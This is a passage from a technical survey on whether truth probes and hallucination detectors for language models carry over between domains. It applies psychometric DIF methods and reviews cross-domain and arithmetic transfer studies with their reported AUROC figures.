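At ETS, specialists review a question that gets a class C result. The equivalent for a probe is to read the true holdings it labels false and look for features they share, such as long sentences or case names.

### Every result is relative to an anchor

Matching on the other probes works only if they behave the same in both domains. Suppose legal wording lowers every probe's score by 1. A true holding on which the other probes average 1.2 would have averaged 2.2 in plain wording, so the tester matches it with a trivia statement that also averages 1.2 but that the model represents less strongly as true. If the scores contain no random error, the tested probe gives both statements 1.2, so the test finds no difference between the domains even though every holding scores 1 too low.

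The other probes serve as the anchor, the indicators that the tester assumes behave the same in all domains. A DIF result shows only how the tested probe differs from its anchor. The −2.13 in the invented example therefore measures how much harsher that probe is on law than the other probes are. It does not include any harshness they all share.

Random error complicates this. Let d be the shift that all the probes share, and r the reliability of the matching total, meaning the share of its variance that comes from the construct. If the probes have equal loadings and the construct varies equally in both domains, the matched statements differ by

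(1 − r)d

With d = 1 and r = 0.9, a gap of 0.1 remains. But a real difference of 1 in how strongly the model believes the statements would leave the same gap, and flagging the probe would then be a false alarm. If scores vary around the matched averages with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.1 will be significant half the time with about 770 statements per domain. *Item Discrimination and Type I Error* (2012) investigates this pattern in human tests, following a warning by Christine DeMars that real differences between groups produce false flags, especially in large samples.

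Analysts usually include the tested indicator in its own matching total. The invented example left it out to keep the comparison simple, but Choi and colleagues cite a proof that doing so leads to too many flags. They also recommend matching on a score from a fitted model when indicators differ in how strongly they respond to the construct, as probes usually do.

### Purification, gold labels and outside evidence

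To purify the anchor, the tester checks every probe, removes the flagged ones from the matching total, and repeats the process until the same probes are flagged twice in a row. In Choi and colleagues' version, a flagged indicator stays in the total but gets separate parameters in each group, as in partial invariance. This keeps more information and allows an indicator to lose its flag in a later round.

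According to Zwick, purification improves detection when most DIF runs in the same direction but can reduce it when DIF in opposite directions balances out. She recommends purification when the likely pattern is unknown.

Like the alignment method, purification relies on most probes being unaffected. Suppose legal wording lowers the scores of probes A, B and C by 1 and leaves D's unchanged. With perfectly reliable scores, D appears to score legal statements 1 point too high when matched on the other three, while A appears to score them only a third of a point too low when matched on B, C and D. The tester therefore flags D first and removes it, even though it is the only unaffected probe, and the remaining three then agree perfectly.

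A tester can also use gold labels to detect a shared shift here, by comparing all true holdings with all true trivia without matching on anything else. This assumes that the construct is truth and that the labels are equally accurate in both domains, but legal labels are easier to get wrong. For example, a probe might accept 84% of true statements and 16% of false ones in every domain. If 10% of the holdings labelled true are really false, the probe will accept only 77% of the holdings with that label. This labelling error alone produces an ETS value of about −1.0, on the border of class B.

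For a belief probe, the tester can match on how consistently the model answers reworded questions, but only if consistency reflects belief equally well in both domains. This may not hold if, for example, the model has learned a stock answer to a common legal question.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used an outside anchor to study language models that rate hate speech. They fixed 70 comments at their positions on a scale based on ratings from 11,143 people, then estimated how severe each of nine models was relative to that scale. They also built a second scale from the models' ratings alone. The two scales ranked comments similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but the models needed much stronger evidence than people did before marking a comment as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide. Without the human scale, this difference could have gone unnoticed because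 the models agreed with each other.

### How many tests and how many statements

Comparing four probes in each of ten domains against trivia takes 40 tests. At the 5% level, an average of two will look significant even if no probe has any DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* likewise notes that when reviewers flag only about 5% of the questions on a school test, many of the flags may be false.

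The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the share of false flags. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × k/m, where k is its position in the list, and flags it and all the smaller ones. If the tests are independent, no more than 5% of flags will be false on average. Tests of probes that read the same model aren't independent, so a tester should confirm the flags on new statements.

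By default, the ETS program does not run with fewer than 100 cases in either group or 400 in total. The counts in each stratum also matter. If no holding reaches the high band, that band adds nothing to either sum in the Mantel–Haenszel formula, so the result describes only the range where the domains overlap.

With large samples, a tester needs an effect-size rule as well as a significance test. In Jodoin and Gierl's simulations, tests with such a rule gave far fewer false positives in large samples but also lost some power. Choi and colleagues suggest setting the effect-size cutoff by simulation. The tester generates many datasets of the same size that have no DIF but keep the observed difference between the groups, calculates the effect size in each, and uses the value that only 1% exceed. This suits probes well because their scores may behave quite differently from the exam answers used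 to set the standard cutoffs.

### DIF across languages, and whether it carries over to domains

*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) applies a related method to benchmark questions, with language models as the test-takers. It needs no predefined groups and places 1,348 models and 5,761 questions on a map according to which models do unusually well on which questions. Questions close together on the map often had the same correct answer, such as "Yes" or "No", so models with equal overall accuracy can differ in which answers they favour. A tester comparing probes across domains should therefore check whether one domain has more questions whose answer is "Yes".

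The closest parallel to a comparison of domains is Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*. They gave 102 models 250 school arithmetic problems in each of 11 languages, and 103 models 400 knowledge questions in each of seven. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The simplest version of item response theory gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

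P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Fuller versions add a discrimination parameter, which controls how steeply P rises with ability, and a guessing parameter. Dhar and colleagues fitted each version separately in every language. Rankings of the arithmetic problems by difficulty had an agreement of 0.54 across languages, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings in all of them. Rankings by discrimination had an agreement of only 0.19.

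They then tested each question's difficulty for DIF relative to English. The anchor was the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages, which left 187 arithmetic problems to test.

| | Arithmetic | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| questions with DIF, average over languages | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| range across languages | 34% to 63% | 21% to 69% |
| average size of shift in difficulty | 1.14 | 1.50 |
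| the same on the ETS scale | 2.7 | 3.5 |

Swahili had the highest rate for knowledge questions and tied with Telugu for the highest in arithmetic. The average shifts are well above the ETS limit of 1.5, but they are averages of absolute values, which estimation error always inflates. The shares of flagged questions account for that error.

Science, technology and mathematics questions had the highest DIF rate of the six subject areas (45%), and humanities questions had the lowest (24%). This is surprising because Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions are more stable across languages, based on the closer agreement in their difficulty rankings. But rankings can agree well overall while many individual questions shift. The difficulty estimates may also have been more precise in the technical subjects, which would make shifts easier to detect.

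Dhar and colleagues say in an appendix that classical DIF matching is ill-defined here. DIF compares groups of equal ability, but these groups are language versions of one test taken by the same models, and language affects how well a model does overall. If a model scores lower in Swahili, there is no separate fact about its ability that shows whether it is worse in Swahili or the Swahili test is harder. Dhar and colleagues use anchor questions to test for DIF without assuming equal ability, but they have to assume that those questions are equally difficult in each language. If translation made every question harder by the same amount, the result would look like lower ability, and a shift shared by all the probes would go undetected for the same reason.

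The objection mostly doesn't apply to comparing domains with a truth probe, because the cases are statements, and whether a legal holding is true doesn't depend on how well the model handles law. Matching true holdings with true trivia is therefore well defined, even if the labels are hard to obtain. The objection applies fully to a belief probe. If the probes' scores, the model's consistency and the probabilities it assigns are all lower in law, we can't tell from those measurements whether the model's beliefs are weaker there or are scored more harshly.

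Translated benchmarks have the advantage that the same question appears in every language. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) uses this to subtract each model's English response from its Chinese response to the same question. Because this doesn't adjust for an underlying trait, the paper doesn't call the result conventional DIF. A trivia question can't be translated into a legal one, so the nearest substitute is to change only the wording, for example by turning "Paris is in France" into "The city of Paris lies within the territory of the French Republic". Such pairs can't detect a shift caused by legal subject matter.

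## Evidence from science, law and other factual domains

Rewording a trivia question cannot make it a legal one, so studying the effect of subject matter requires comparing different questions. Most of the evidence comes from transfer experiments, which train a detector in one domain and test it in another. A fall in AUROC is evidence of a subject-matter effect only if the domains share the same question format, prompt, labelling rule and difficulty, and few experiments keep all four the same.

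### A six-domain transfer matrix

Cheng Gao and colleagues predicted a model's errors on trivia questions from fewer than 0.1% of its feed-forward neurons, the units in each layer that process one token at a time. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) builds on this work by testing whether such neurons also predict errors in other fields, and includes a full transfer matrix for six domains.

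They gave five open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, 1,000 questions from each of six datasets:

- trivia: open-ended general knowledge questions
- law: choosing the correct holding of a court case from five options
- finance: classifying a phrase from financial news as positive, negative or neutral
- science: school science questions with four options
- morals: judging whether an action is wrong
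- code: deciding whether a piece of code contains a security vulnerability

For each question, Vaddi and Vaddi recorded how much every neuron contributed to the hidden state, calculated as a‖w‖, where a is the neuron's activation and w is the list of weights through which it affects the hidden state. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers of 8,960 neurons, which gives 322,560 numbers per question. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the total size of the classifier's weights and so drives most of them to exactly zero. The few neurons with nonzero weights are the "hallucination neurons" for that domain.

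A high score predicts a wrong answer. The table gives the AUROCs, averaged over the five models.

| Trained on | Trivia | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trivia | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
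| morals | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

Probes average 0.783 when tested in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in other domains. Every model has this gap, from 0.160 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.294 in Phi-3.5-mini, with no clear trend by model size. Probes transfer best between law and science. In Mistral 7B, they score 0.873 from law to science and 0.845 from science to law, nearly matching probes trained in the target domain.

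The averages hide some reversals. In the results for individual models, 42 of the 150 transfer cells have an AUROC below 0.5. Most are only slightly below, but Nemotron 4B's code detector scores 0.210 on morals. The law detectors' average on morals is near chance, at 0.552, but the figure is 0.779 in Nemotron and 0.256 in Phi.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination is not a single mechanism, because different subjects involve different hallucination neurons. They also tested whether these neurons cause errors by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3 while three of the models answered new questions. Switching the neurons off changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.2 percentage points in their own domain and 0.01 points in other domains. Tripling their activations changed it by less than half a point, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The neurons therefore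 predict errors but have little effect on them, which weakens the case for separate mechanisms.

### What else differed between the six domains

"Hallucination" in this study means any answer that doesn't match the answer key, including labelling a neutral financial phrase as positive or missing a security flaw. These errors have little in common with inventing a court case, so a trivia detector may fail on these tasks because they involve a different construct. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the averages are still 0.820 within domains and 0.615 across them when we keep only trivia, law and science.

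Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that law and science share neurons because both require structured logical reasoning, but question format may explain more. Of the six domains, only law and science have the model pick from a list of answers to a factual question. The neurons might respond to how strongly the model favors one option over the others. If so, they would predict errors in both domains without any shared reasoning. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has tested it. One test would be to ask the same science questions without the options and see whether the law detector still works on them. Format can't be the only factor, though, because trivia and morals have different formats and still transfer to each other better than average.

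A similar effect could produce the reversals. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time in two yes-or-no tasks. In the first, 70% of its "yes" answers and 30% of its "no" answers are wrong, and in the second these figures are swapped. A detector that registers only whether the answer was "yes" has an AUROC of 0.70 on the first task and 0.30 on the second. Nemotron's code detector may be doing something like this. Its AUROC on code is only 0.563, so whatever it detects has little to do with errors about code. On morals its AUROC is 0.210, which would become 0.790 if its scores were reversed.

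Some test sets are also very small. Llama's morals results rest on 26 questions. If half of the 26 answers are wrong, a detector that scores answers at random will have an AUROC between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of samples. Llama's trivia detector scored higher on these questions (0.876) than the detector trained on morals (0.805). The most extreme reversals come from larger sets, of 66 and 192 questions, and are too far from 0.5 to be sampling noise.

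The selected neurons also vary between training runs. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each classifier with different random seeds, the selected sets had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.467, meaning that 46.7% of the neurons in at least one set were in both. Two sets of 100 neurons with that similarity would share about 64. An L1 penalty tends to keep one of several neurons that carry the same information, and small changes in the data can determine which. Finding different neurons for law and trivia would therefore be evidence of different mechanisms only if the two sets overlapped much less than sets from two runs on the same domain. The prompt also affects the selection. Asking Phi to think step by step about the trivia questions raised the number of selected neurons from 71 to 171.

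### Training on simple statements

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found much better transfer. They trained four kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B, using true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, about cities, animals, chemical symbols, inventors, Spanish words and scientific facts. They then tested the probes on TriviaQA, the source of Vaddi and Vaddi's trivia questions, and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. For each MMLU question, the probes scored the correct answer and one wrong answer.

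The probes separated correct from wrong answers on both sets. They also generally had higher AUROCs on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. If each subject had a separate truth signal, the probes trained on MMLU should have done better.

This comparison favours the simple statements in some ways. Their gold labels usually agree with what Llama has learned, but the labels on hard exam questions often won't, which makes training on them noisier. Bao and colleagues also chose the layer by how well it separated simple statements. A probe trained on all 57 subjects together isn't specialised in any of them, so the result doesn't show that the statement probe would beat one trained only on law. The average could also hide poor results in some subjects.

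Vaddi and Vaddi tested a close variant of the Llama model that Bao and colleagues used, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. The training data is a more likely reason. Vaddi and Vaddi's detectors learned to separate a model's wrong answers from its right ones, but right and wrong answers can differ in many ways besides truth, such as how obscure the question is. Bao and colleagues used matched true and false statements, including negations, which remove some of these other differences. Their probes could also use the whole hidden state, while Vaddi and Vaddi's detectors used only a few neurons. No experiment has yet tested these differences between the studies one at a time.

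Results also depend on the model. In Llama 2 7B, Bao and colleagues found a clear separation between true and false statements only for Spanish words. Probes trained on affirmative statements in that model did no better than chance on the negated versions for any of the six topics. They beat chance on four topics in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Results from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters may therefore understate how well probes transfer in larger models.

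Bao and colleagues also report transfer to news summaries, but that test has a confound. The true summaries were human-written ones from the dataset, while the false ones came from a collection of machine-written summaries, so a probe that only detected machine writing would do well.

### Changing the subject but not the sentence

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* isolates subject matter better, because all its statements relate two things in the same simple way. They match a city with its country, a drug with a condition it treats, or a word with its meaning. Each set contains both affirmative and negated statements. In addition to true and false statements, each set has a third class that uses invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no grounds to treat as either true or false.

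Across 16 models, ordinary true-or-false probes that read only the last token transferred poorly between the three subjects. A new method called sAwMIL transferred better. It looks at every token in a statement, finds those with the strongest signal, and trains its final classifiers on them, one each for true, false and neither. A last step turns the classifiers' scores into three probabilities.

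The performance measure makes the poor transfer hard to interpret. The study used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement between predicted and actual labels, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Unlike AUROC, it depends on where the thresholds lie, so a probe could rank drug statements perfectly and still do badly because all its scores had shifted. The true-or-false probes were also at a disadvantage because they had no class for invented names, and a statement counted as "neither" only if the probe gave no clear answer. They often confidently labelled statements with invented names true or false, so some of their apparent failure to transfer may be a failure to detect invented names. Difficulty also varied between domains, since models have probably learned more about cities than about drugs.

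All but one of the probes also came with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. This guarantee holds when new statements come from the same source as those used to set up the procedure, so it may not hold when the subject changes.

The study also altered hidden states along each probe's direction and measured how much more this affected the correct next word than a random one. The standardised effect was 0.439 for sAwMIL, 0.155 for the difference of means, and 0.411 for the method that separates truth from polarity. That last method had almost as large an effect as sAwMIL but transferred poorly, so a direction can affect what a model writes without giving scores that carry over to other subjects.

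### Changing the dataset but not the task

Probes can also fail to transfer between datasets that share a task and do not differ in specialism. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about Wikipedia passages, with RAGTruth, a collection of model responses based on supplied documents. One part of RAGTruth also consists of questions about short passages. The table gives AUROCs on SQuAD and that part of RAGTruth for logistic regression probes on Llama 2 7B.

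| Trained on | Tested on RAGTruth questions | Tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions | 0.690 | 0.509 |
| SQuAD | 0.506 | 0.686 |

Both transfers are at chance, possibly because the datasets were labeled differently. Human annotators marked the hallucinations in RAGTruth, while another language model compared each SQuAD answer with a reference. An answer with an unsupported detail might count as a hallucination in RAGTruth but as correct in SQuAD. If a change of dataset alone can reduce AUROC to 0.5, a similar fall between trivia and law doesn't show that the change of subject caused it.

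Dubanowska and colleagues also showed how mixing tasks can inflate a detector's results. Besides question answering, RAGTruth includes summarising news and describing a business from structured data. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the business descriptions, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector, scored 0.732 on the three tasks combined, but 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions. Most of ReDeEP's apparent success could come from recognising which task a response belongs to, which a simple probe can do perfectly from the hidden states.

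*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) controlled more of these factors by using the same prompt, detector design and judge (GPT-4o) for two sets of Arabic questions. One was a translation of TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The other was HalluScore, which was written in Arabic and includes questions on Arab culture and religion. The paper's "cross-domain" test measures transfer between these two sets, each of which mixes subjects, so it doesn't compare subjects such as science and law. The detector also differs from a truth probe because it uses token probabilities and measures of how hidden states and attention change between layers.

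Averaged over six models, detectors trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.70 on HalluScore, slightly above the 0.68 of detectors trained on HalluScore itself. On TruthfulQA, detectors trained on HalluScore had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for those trained on TruthfulQA. Alansari and colleagues suggest that the TruthfulQA answers provide a cleaner training signal.

But the HalluScore results depend on very few correct answers. For Phi-4-mini, the detector trained on HalluScore has an F1 score of 0.9777. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong answers that are flagged). A detector that flagged all 206 test answers would get exactly this score if 197 were wrong and nine were correct. With only nine correct answers, the apparent improvement from 0.57 to 0.72 after transfer could easily be chance. The small spreads that Alansari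 and colleagues report come from repeated training runs and don't include this uncertainty.

### Allowing for the difficulty of the target domain

A low AUROC after transfer may also mean that errors in the target domain are hard to detect by any method. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful baseline. It compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using a common procedure for writing prompts, labelling answers and splitting the data. Detectors that need training were trained and tested on the same dataset, so the main results don't measure transfer. None of the datasets is specifically about law.

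Results varied widely even when probes were trained and tested on the same domain. On Llama 3.1 8B, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 for choosing software tools, 0.81 for question answering and 0.67 for news summaries. A probe transferred from another domain that scored 0.65 would therefore be only 0.02 below the same-domain score for summaries, but 0.28 below it for software tools. Same-domain scores also depend on the model. Another probe, trained to predict how much a model's answers vary in meaning, scored 0.81 on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.66 with Llama 3.2 3B.

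A simple way to allow for difficulty is to calculate how much of the achievable improvement over chance a probe keeps:

share kept = (AUROC after transfer − 0.5) / (AUROC of a probe trained on the target − 0.5)

In Vaddi and Vaddi's results, probes trained on trivia keep 28% when tested on law, and probes trained on science keep 75%. This ratio is unreliable when its denominator is small, as it is for code.

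### What the studies controlled and reported

The table lists the main features that each study held constant, those that varied along with the domain, and the performance measures it reported.

| Study | Held constant | Also varied | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi | features, training method | format, type of error, difficulty | AUROC |
| Bao and colleagues | probe types, layer | format, prompt, difficulty | AUROC, calibration, one fixed threshold |
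| *The Trilemma of Truth* | sentence form, types of label | difficulty | a measure that depends on thresholds |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | task, in the question-answering comparison | labelling rule, source of the questions | AUROC, precision, recall, F1 |
| Alansari and colleagues | language, prompt, judge, detector design | difficulty, share of wrong answers | AUROC, F1, precision–recall area |
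| Li and colleagues (no transfer) | labelling procedure, data splits | format, difficulty | AUROC, running cost |

The most direct test for a difference in intercept is to compare the average scores of true statements in different subjects. None of the main results includes this comparison, but three of the studies give enough information to show what can happen to a threshold.

In the experiments by Alansari and colleagues, the Qwen2.5 detector trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.71 on HalluScore, close to the 0.76 of the detector trained on HalluScore itself. But at the same threshold of 0.5, its F1 score was 0.34 instead of 0.84, which means it flagged only about a fifth of the wrong answers. The lower F1 doesn't prove that the scores lack invariance, because a difference in error rates could also explain it. Based on the precision figures, Qwen appears to have given a much larger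 share of wrong answers on HalluScore, and a detector trained where errors are rarer will assign lower probabilities of error to all answers. To separate the two explanations, we would need the scores of correct and wrong answers in each set.

Dubanowska and colleagues found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, trained on all of RAGTruth, caught 78% of the hallucinations there. On SQuAD it caught all of them, but it also flagged nearly every correct answer.

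Bao and colleagues used a probe with a threshold of 0.5 to accept or reject answers that Llama had generated for TriviaQA. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with 55% of all answers. These figures imply that it accepted 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. That threshold is far too lenient for a truth probe, but it might be reasonable for a belief probe, since Llama wrote the wrong answers itself and may have represented many of them as true.

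The calibration results for MMLU come from a test with one correct and one wrong answer for every question, so they may not hold in domains where the proportion of correct answers is different.

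## Evidence from arithmetic and multi-step problems

A probe may fail on arithmetic because it is a separate domain, where a model usually has to calculate an answer instead of recalling it, or simply because arithmetic problems tend to take more steps than trivia questions. Problems in other subjects can also take several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Experiments that vary the subject and the number of steps separately suggest that the number of steps matters more than the subject.

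### A trivia probe that reads only the question

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a difference-of-means probe on TriviaQA to predict, before a model starts answering, whether it will answer correctly. They tested the probe on five other sets of questions. Three ask for facts: which country a city is in, when a notable person was born, and which country won an Olympic event. The fourth contains simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the fifth, GSM8K, contains school word problems that each need several calculations.

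The table gives AUROCs. The last rows show two baselines, with scores averaged over the same six models. One is a classifier trained on TriviaQA. Its only input is the text of the question, which a separate OpenAI model converts to numbers. The other is the confidence each model states when asked.

| | Trivia | People | Cities | Sums | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.722 | 0.732 | 0.858 | 0.680 | 0.534 |
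| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.760 | 0.880 | 0.782 | 0.645 | 0.579 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.601 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.680 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.670 | 0.578 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.735 | 0.825 | 0.879 | 0.847 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.835 | 0.770 | 0.499 |
| **Probe, average** | 0.776 | 0.749 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.665 | 0.557 |
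| Question text, average | 0.807 | 0.657 | 0.683 | 0.444 | 0.613 | 0.575 |
| Stated confidence, average | 0.572 | 0.577 | 0.631 | 0.612 | 0.553 | 0.543 |

The probe transfers to simple sums about as well as it does to cities, so the subject of arithmetic doesn't in itself make it fail. The text classifier outperforms the probe on trivia but falls below chance on sums, which suggests that the probe measures something more general than which trivia topics are hard. Llama 3.3 70B is an exception on sums, since its stated confidence (0.913) predicts its success better than the probe does.

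Nothing tested works well on GSM8K, and more trivia training data doesn't help. The probe performs well on other datasets with only 160 training examples, and 2,560 are enough to match the full set of 48,540, but its AUROC on GSM8K stays near chance at every size.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the model may represent factual and arithmetic correctness along separate directions. The results on simple sums count against a general split of this kind. So do the results on Olympic medals, a factual dataset they describe as harder and multi-hop, where the probe averages only 0.665. The team also found that directions fitted to the smaller datasets were mostly close to perpendicular, so a separate direction for GSM8K wouldn't show that arithmetic is a special case.

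Even probes trained on GSM8K word problems have difficulty predicting success on them. They classify 65% to 67% of cases correctly, compared with 83% to 96% for probes trained and tested on simple sums. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the word problems, far fewer than similar models usually solve when they can write out their working, so they probably answered immediately.

The choice of layer explains part of the failure in some models. In Llama 3.3 70B, layer 76 was best for trivia, but at that layer the trivia probe scored 0.499 on GSM8K. At layer 32 it scored 0.625, and its AUROC on simple sums rose from 0.835 to 0.979. These gains are somewhat overstated because the layer was chosen separately for each test set.

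The same experiments show a difference that AUROC misses. With a threshold set on trivia, the Ministral probe's accuracy on cities was 0.500, despite an AUROC of 0.840. A probe trained on cities reached an accuracy of 0.774. For Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, the accuracy was 0.520 with the trivia threshold and 0.943 with a probe trained on sums. These accuracies seem to give correct and incorrect answers equal weight, because the GSM8K figure is about 0.50 for every model although the models' success rates differ widely. If so, Ministral's probe put nearly all the city questions on the same side of the threshold, whether or not the model answered them correctly, which means the intercept for predicting correctness differs greatly between trivia and cities.

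### Sums, counting and the number of steps

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi separated subject from difficulty more directly in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They wrote nine sets of true and false statements, six about the locations of cities and three about arithmetic, and increased the number of steps within each subject.

| Task | Shortened example | What checking it takes |
|---|---|---|
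| F0 | Paris is in France | one fact |
| F1 | Paris is not in Australia | one fact and a negation |
| F2 | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | two facts |
| F3 | Exactly 2 are in France: Paris, Marseille | counting over two cities |
| F4 | Exactly 2 are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | counting over five cities |
| F5 | Exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 in Greece, from a list of six | two counts |
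| A1 | 37 + 15 = 52 | one operation |
| A2 | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | two operations |
| A3 | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | three operations |

False sums are wrong by at most 10, so a rough estimate isn't enough to reject them. Poulis and colleagues trained a logistic probe for every task at every layer of four models, two Llama and two Gemma, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers.

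At layer 25, a probe trained only on one-operation sums separated true from false statements about cities almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0, F1 and F2. But a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of only 0.57 on F4, although both tasks are about which cities are in which country. A probe trained on F4 itself reached 0.82, so the F3 probe achieved 22% of the possible improvement over chance.

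Arithmetic has a similar difficulty boundary, which appeared in all four models. Probes trained on A1 did much worse on A2 and worse still on A3, and even probes trained on A2 scored below 0.65 on A3.

Poulis and colleagues varied the length of F4's list to find what makes the task hard. With two cities, a probe trained and tested on the same task was nearly perfect. Performance dropped with three cities, then changed little with four or five. This suggests that counting is the obstacle, since a statement about two cities can be checked without counting, by asking whether both are in the country.

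That shortcut also makes the transfer result harder to interpret. A probe trained on F3 might score whether all the listed cities match the country, much as the other probe learned whether the first number was bigger. It would then do well on F3 and badly on F4 for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that statement length is another confound, because their harder statements are also longer. They also didn't test whether the models could answer the harder questions, so the signal on F4 and A3 may be weak partly because the models hadn't determined whether the statements were true.

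### Layer and instructions

Probes can detect the truth of a simple fact at much earlier layers than the truth of a sum. Probes for F0 to F3 were nearly perfect from the early or middle layers, while those for sums and for longer counts needed later ones. At layer 12, the A1 probe had an AUROC of only about 0.65.

Bürger and colleagues had studied the general and polarity-dependent truth directions at layer 12 as well. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Comparing facts with sums at layer 12 would therefore use a factual direction still mixed with polarity and a sum whose truth the model had barely begun to represent, and the resulting gap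 would look like a difference between domains.

Prompts also affect truth directions and how well probes transfer. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without the instruction. Transfer from sums to simple facts improved, reaching 1.0 for probes trained on A1 and 0.96 for those trained on A2. Replacing the question with a meaningless phrase or "Read the following sentence", while keeping "Answer:", didn't have this effect. In the Gemma models, the improvement was mainly in transfer from counting to simple facts.

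The instruction did not help probes transfer to the harder tasks in any of the models. Transfer is therefore asymmetric, since a probe trained on two-operation sums can work on simple facts, but one trained on simple facts fails on counting. If facts and sums had unrelated truth directions, transfer should fail both ways.

### Reading the solution as well as the question

Probes do much better on mathematics when they are run on the model's written solution. Obeso and colleagues tested their fabricated-entity probes on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems harder than those in GSM8K. They scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, then checked whether high scores predicted wrong final answers.

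| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| linear probe | 0.845 | 0.864 |
| probe with fine-tuned adapters | 0.885 | 0.875 |
| disagreement among 10 sampled answers | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| uncertainty about the next token | 0.782 | 0.689 |
| improbability of the chosen token | 0.714 | 0.780 |

Neither the linear probe nor the trivia probe was trained on mathematics, so these results seem to contradict the failure on GSM8K. But the training data were broader than the phrase "fabricated entities" suggests, and included dates, quantities and some longer false claims, along with thousands of TriviaQA answers labelled as correct or incorrect.

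Taking the highest score also makes long solutions more likely to be flagged as wrong. If each token of a correct solution has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a 200-token solution has an 18% chance of at least one and an 800-token solution has a 55% chance. Harder problems usually need longer solutions and produce more errors, so length alone could account for some of the AUROC. Length probably doesn't explain all of it, because Obeso and colleagues scored the two token-based baselines the same way and both did worse than the probe.

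Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning at these points and used another model to grade each intermediate answer. They then trained a small probe to predict the grade from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each attempt. Many of the best probes were linear.

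The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and KnowLogic is a set of logic puzzles based on everyday knowledge. The figure in brackets is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a probe's predicted probability and the share of answers that are correct.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
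|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |
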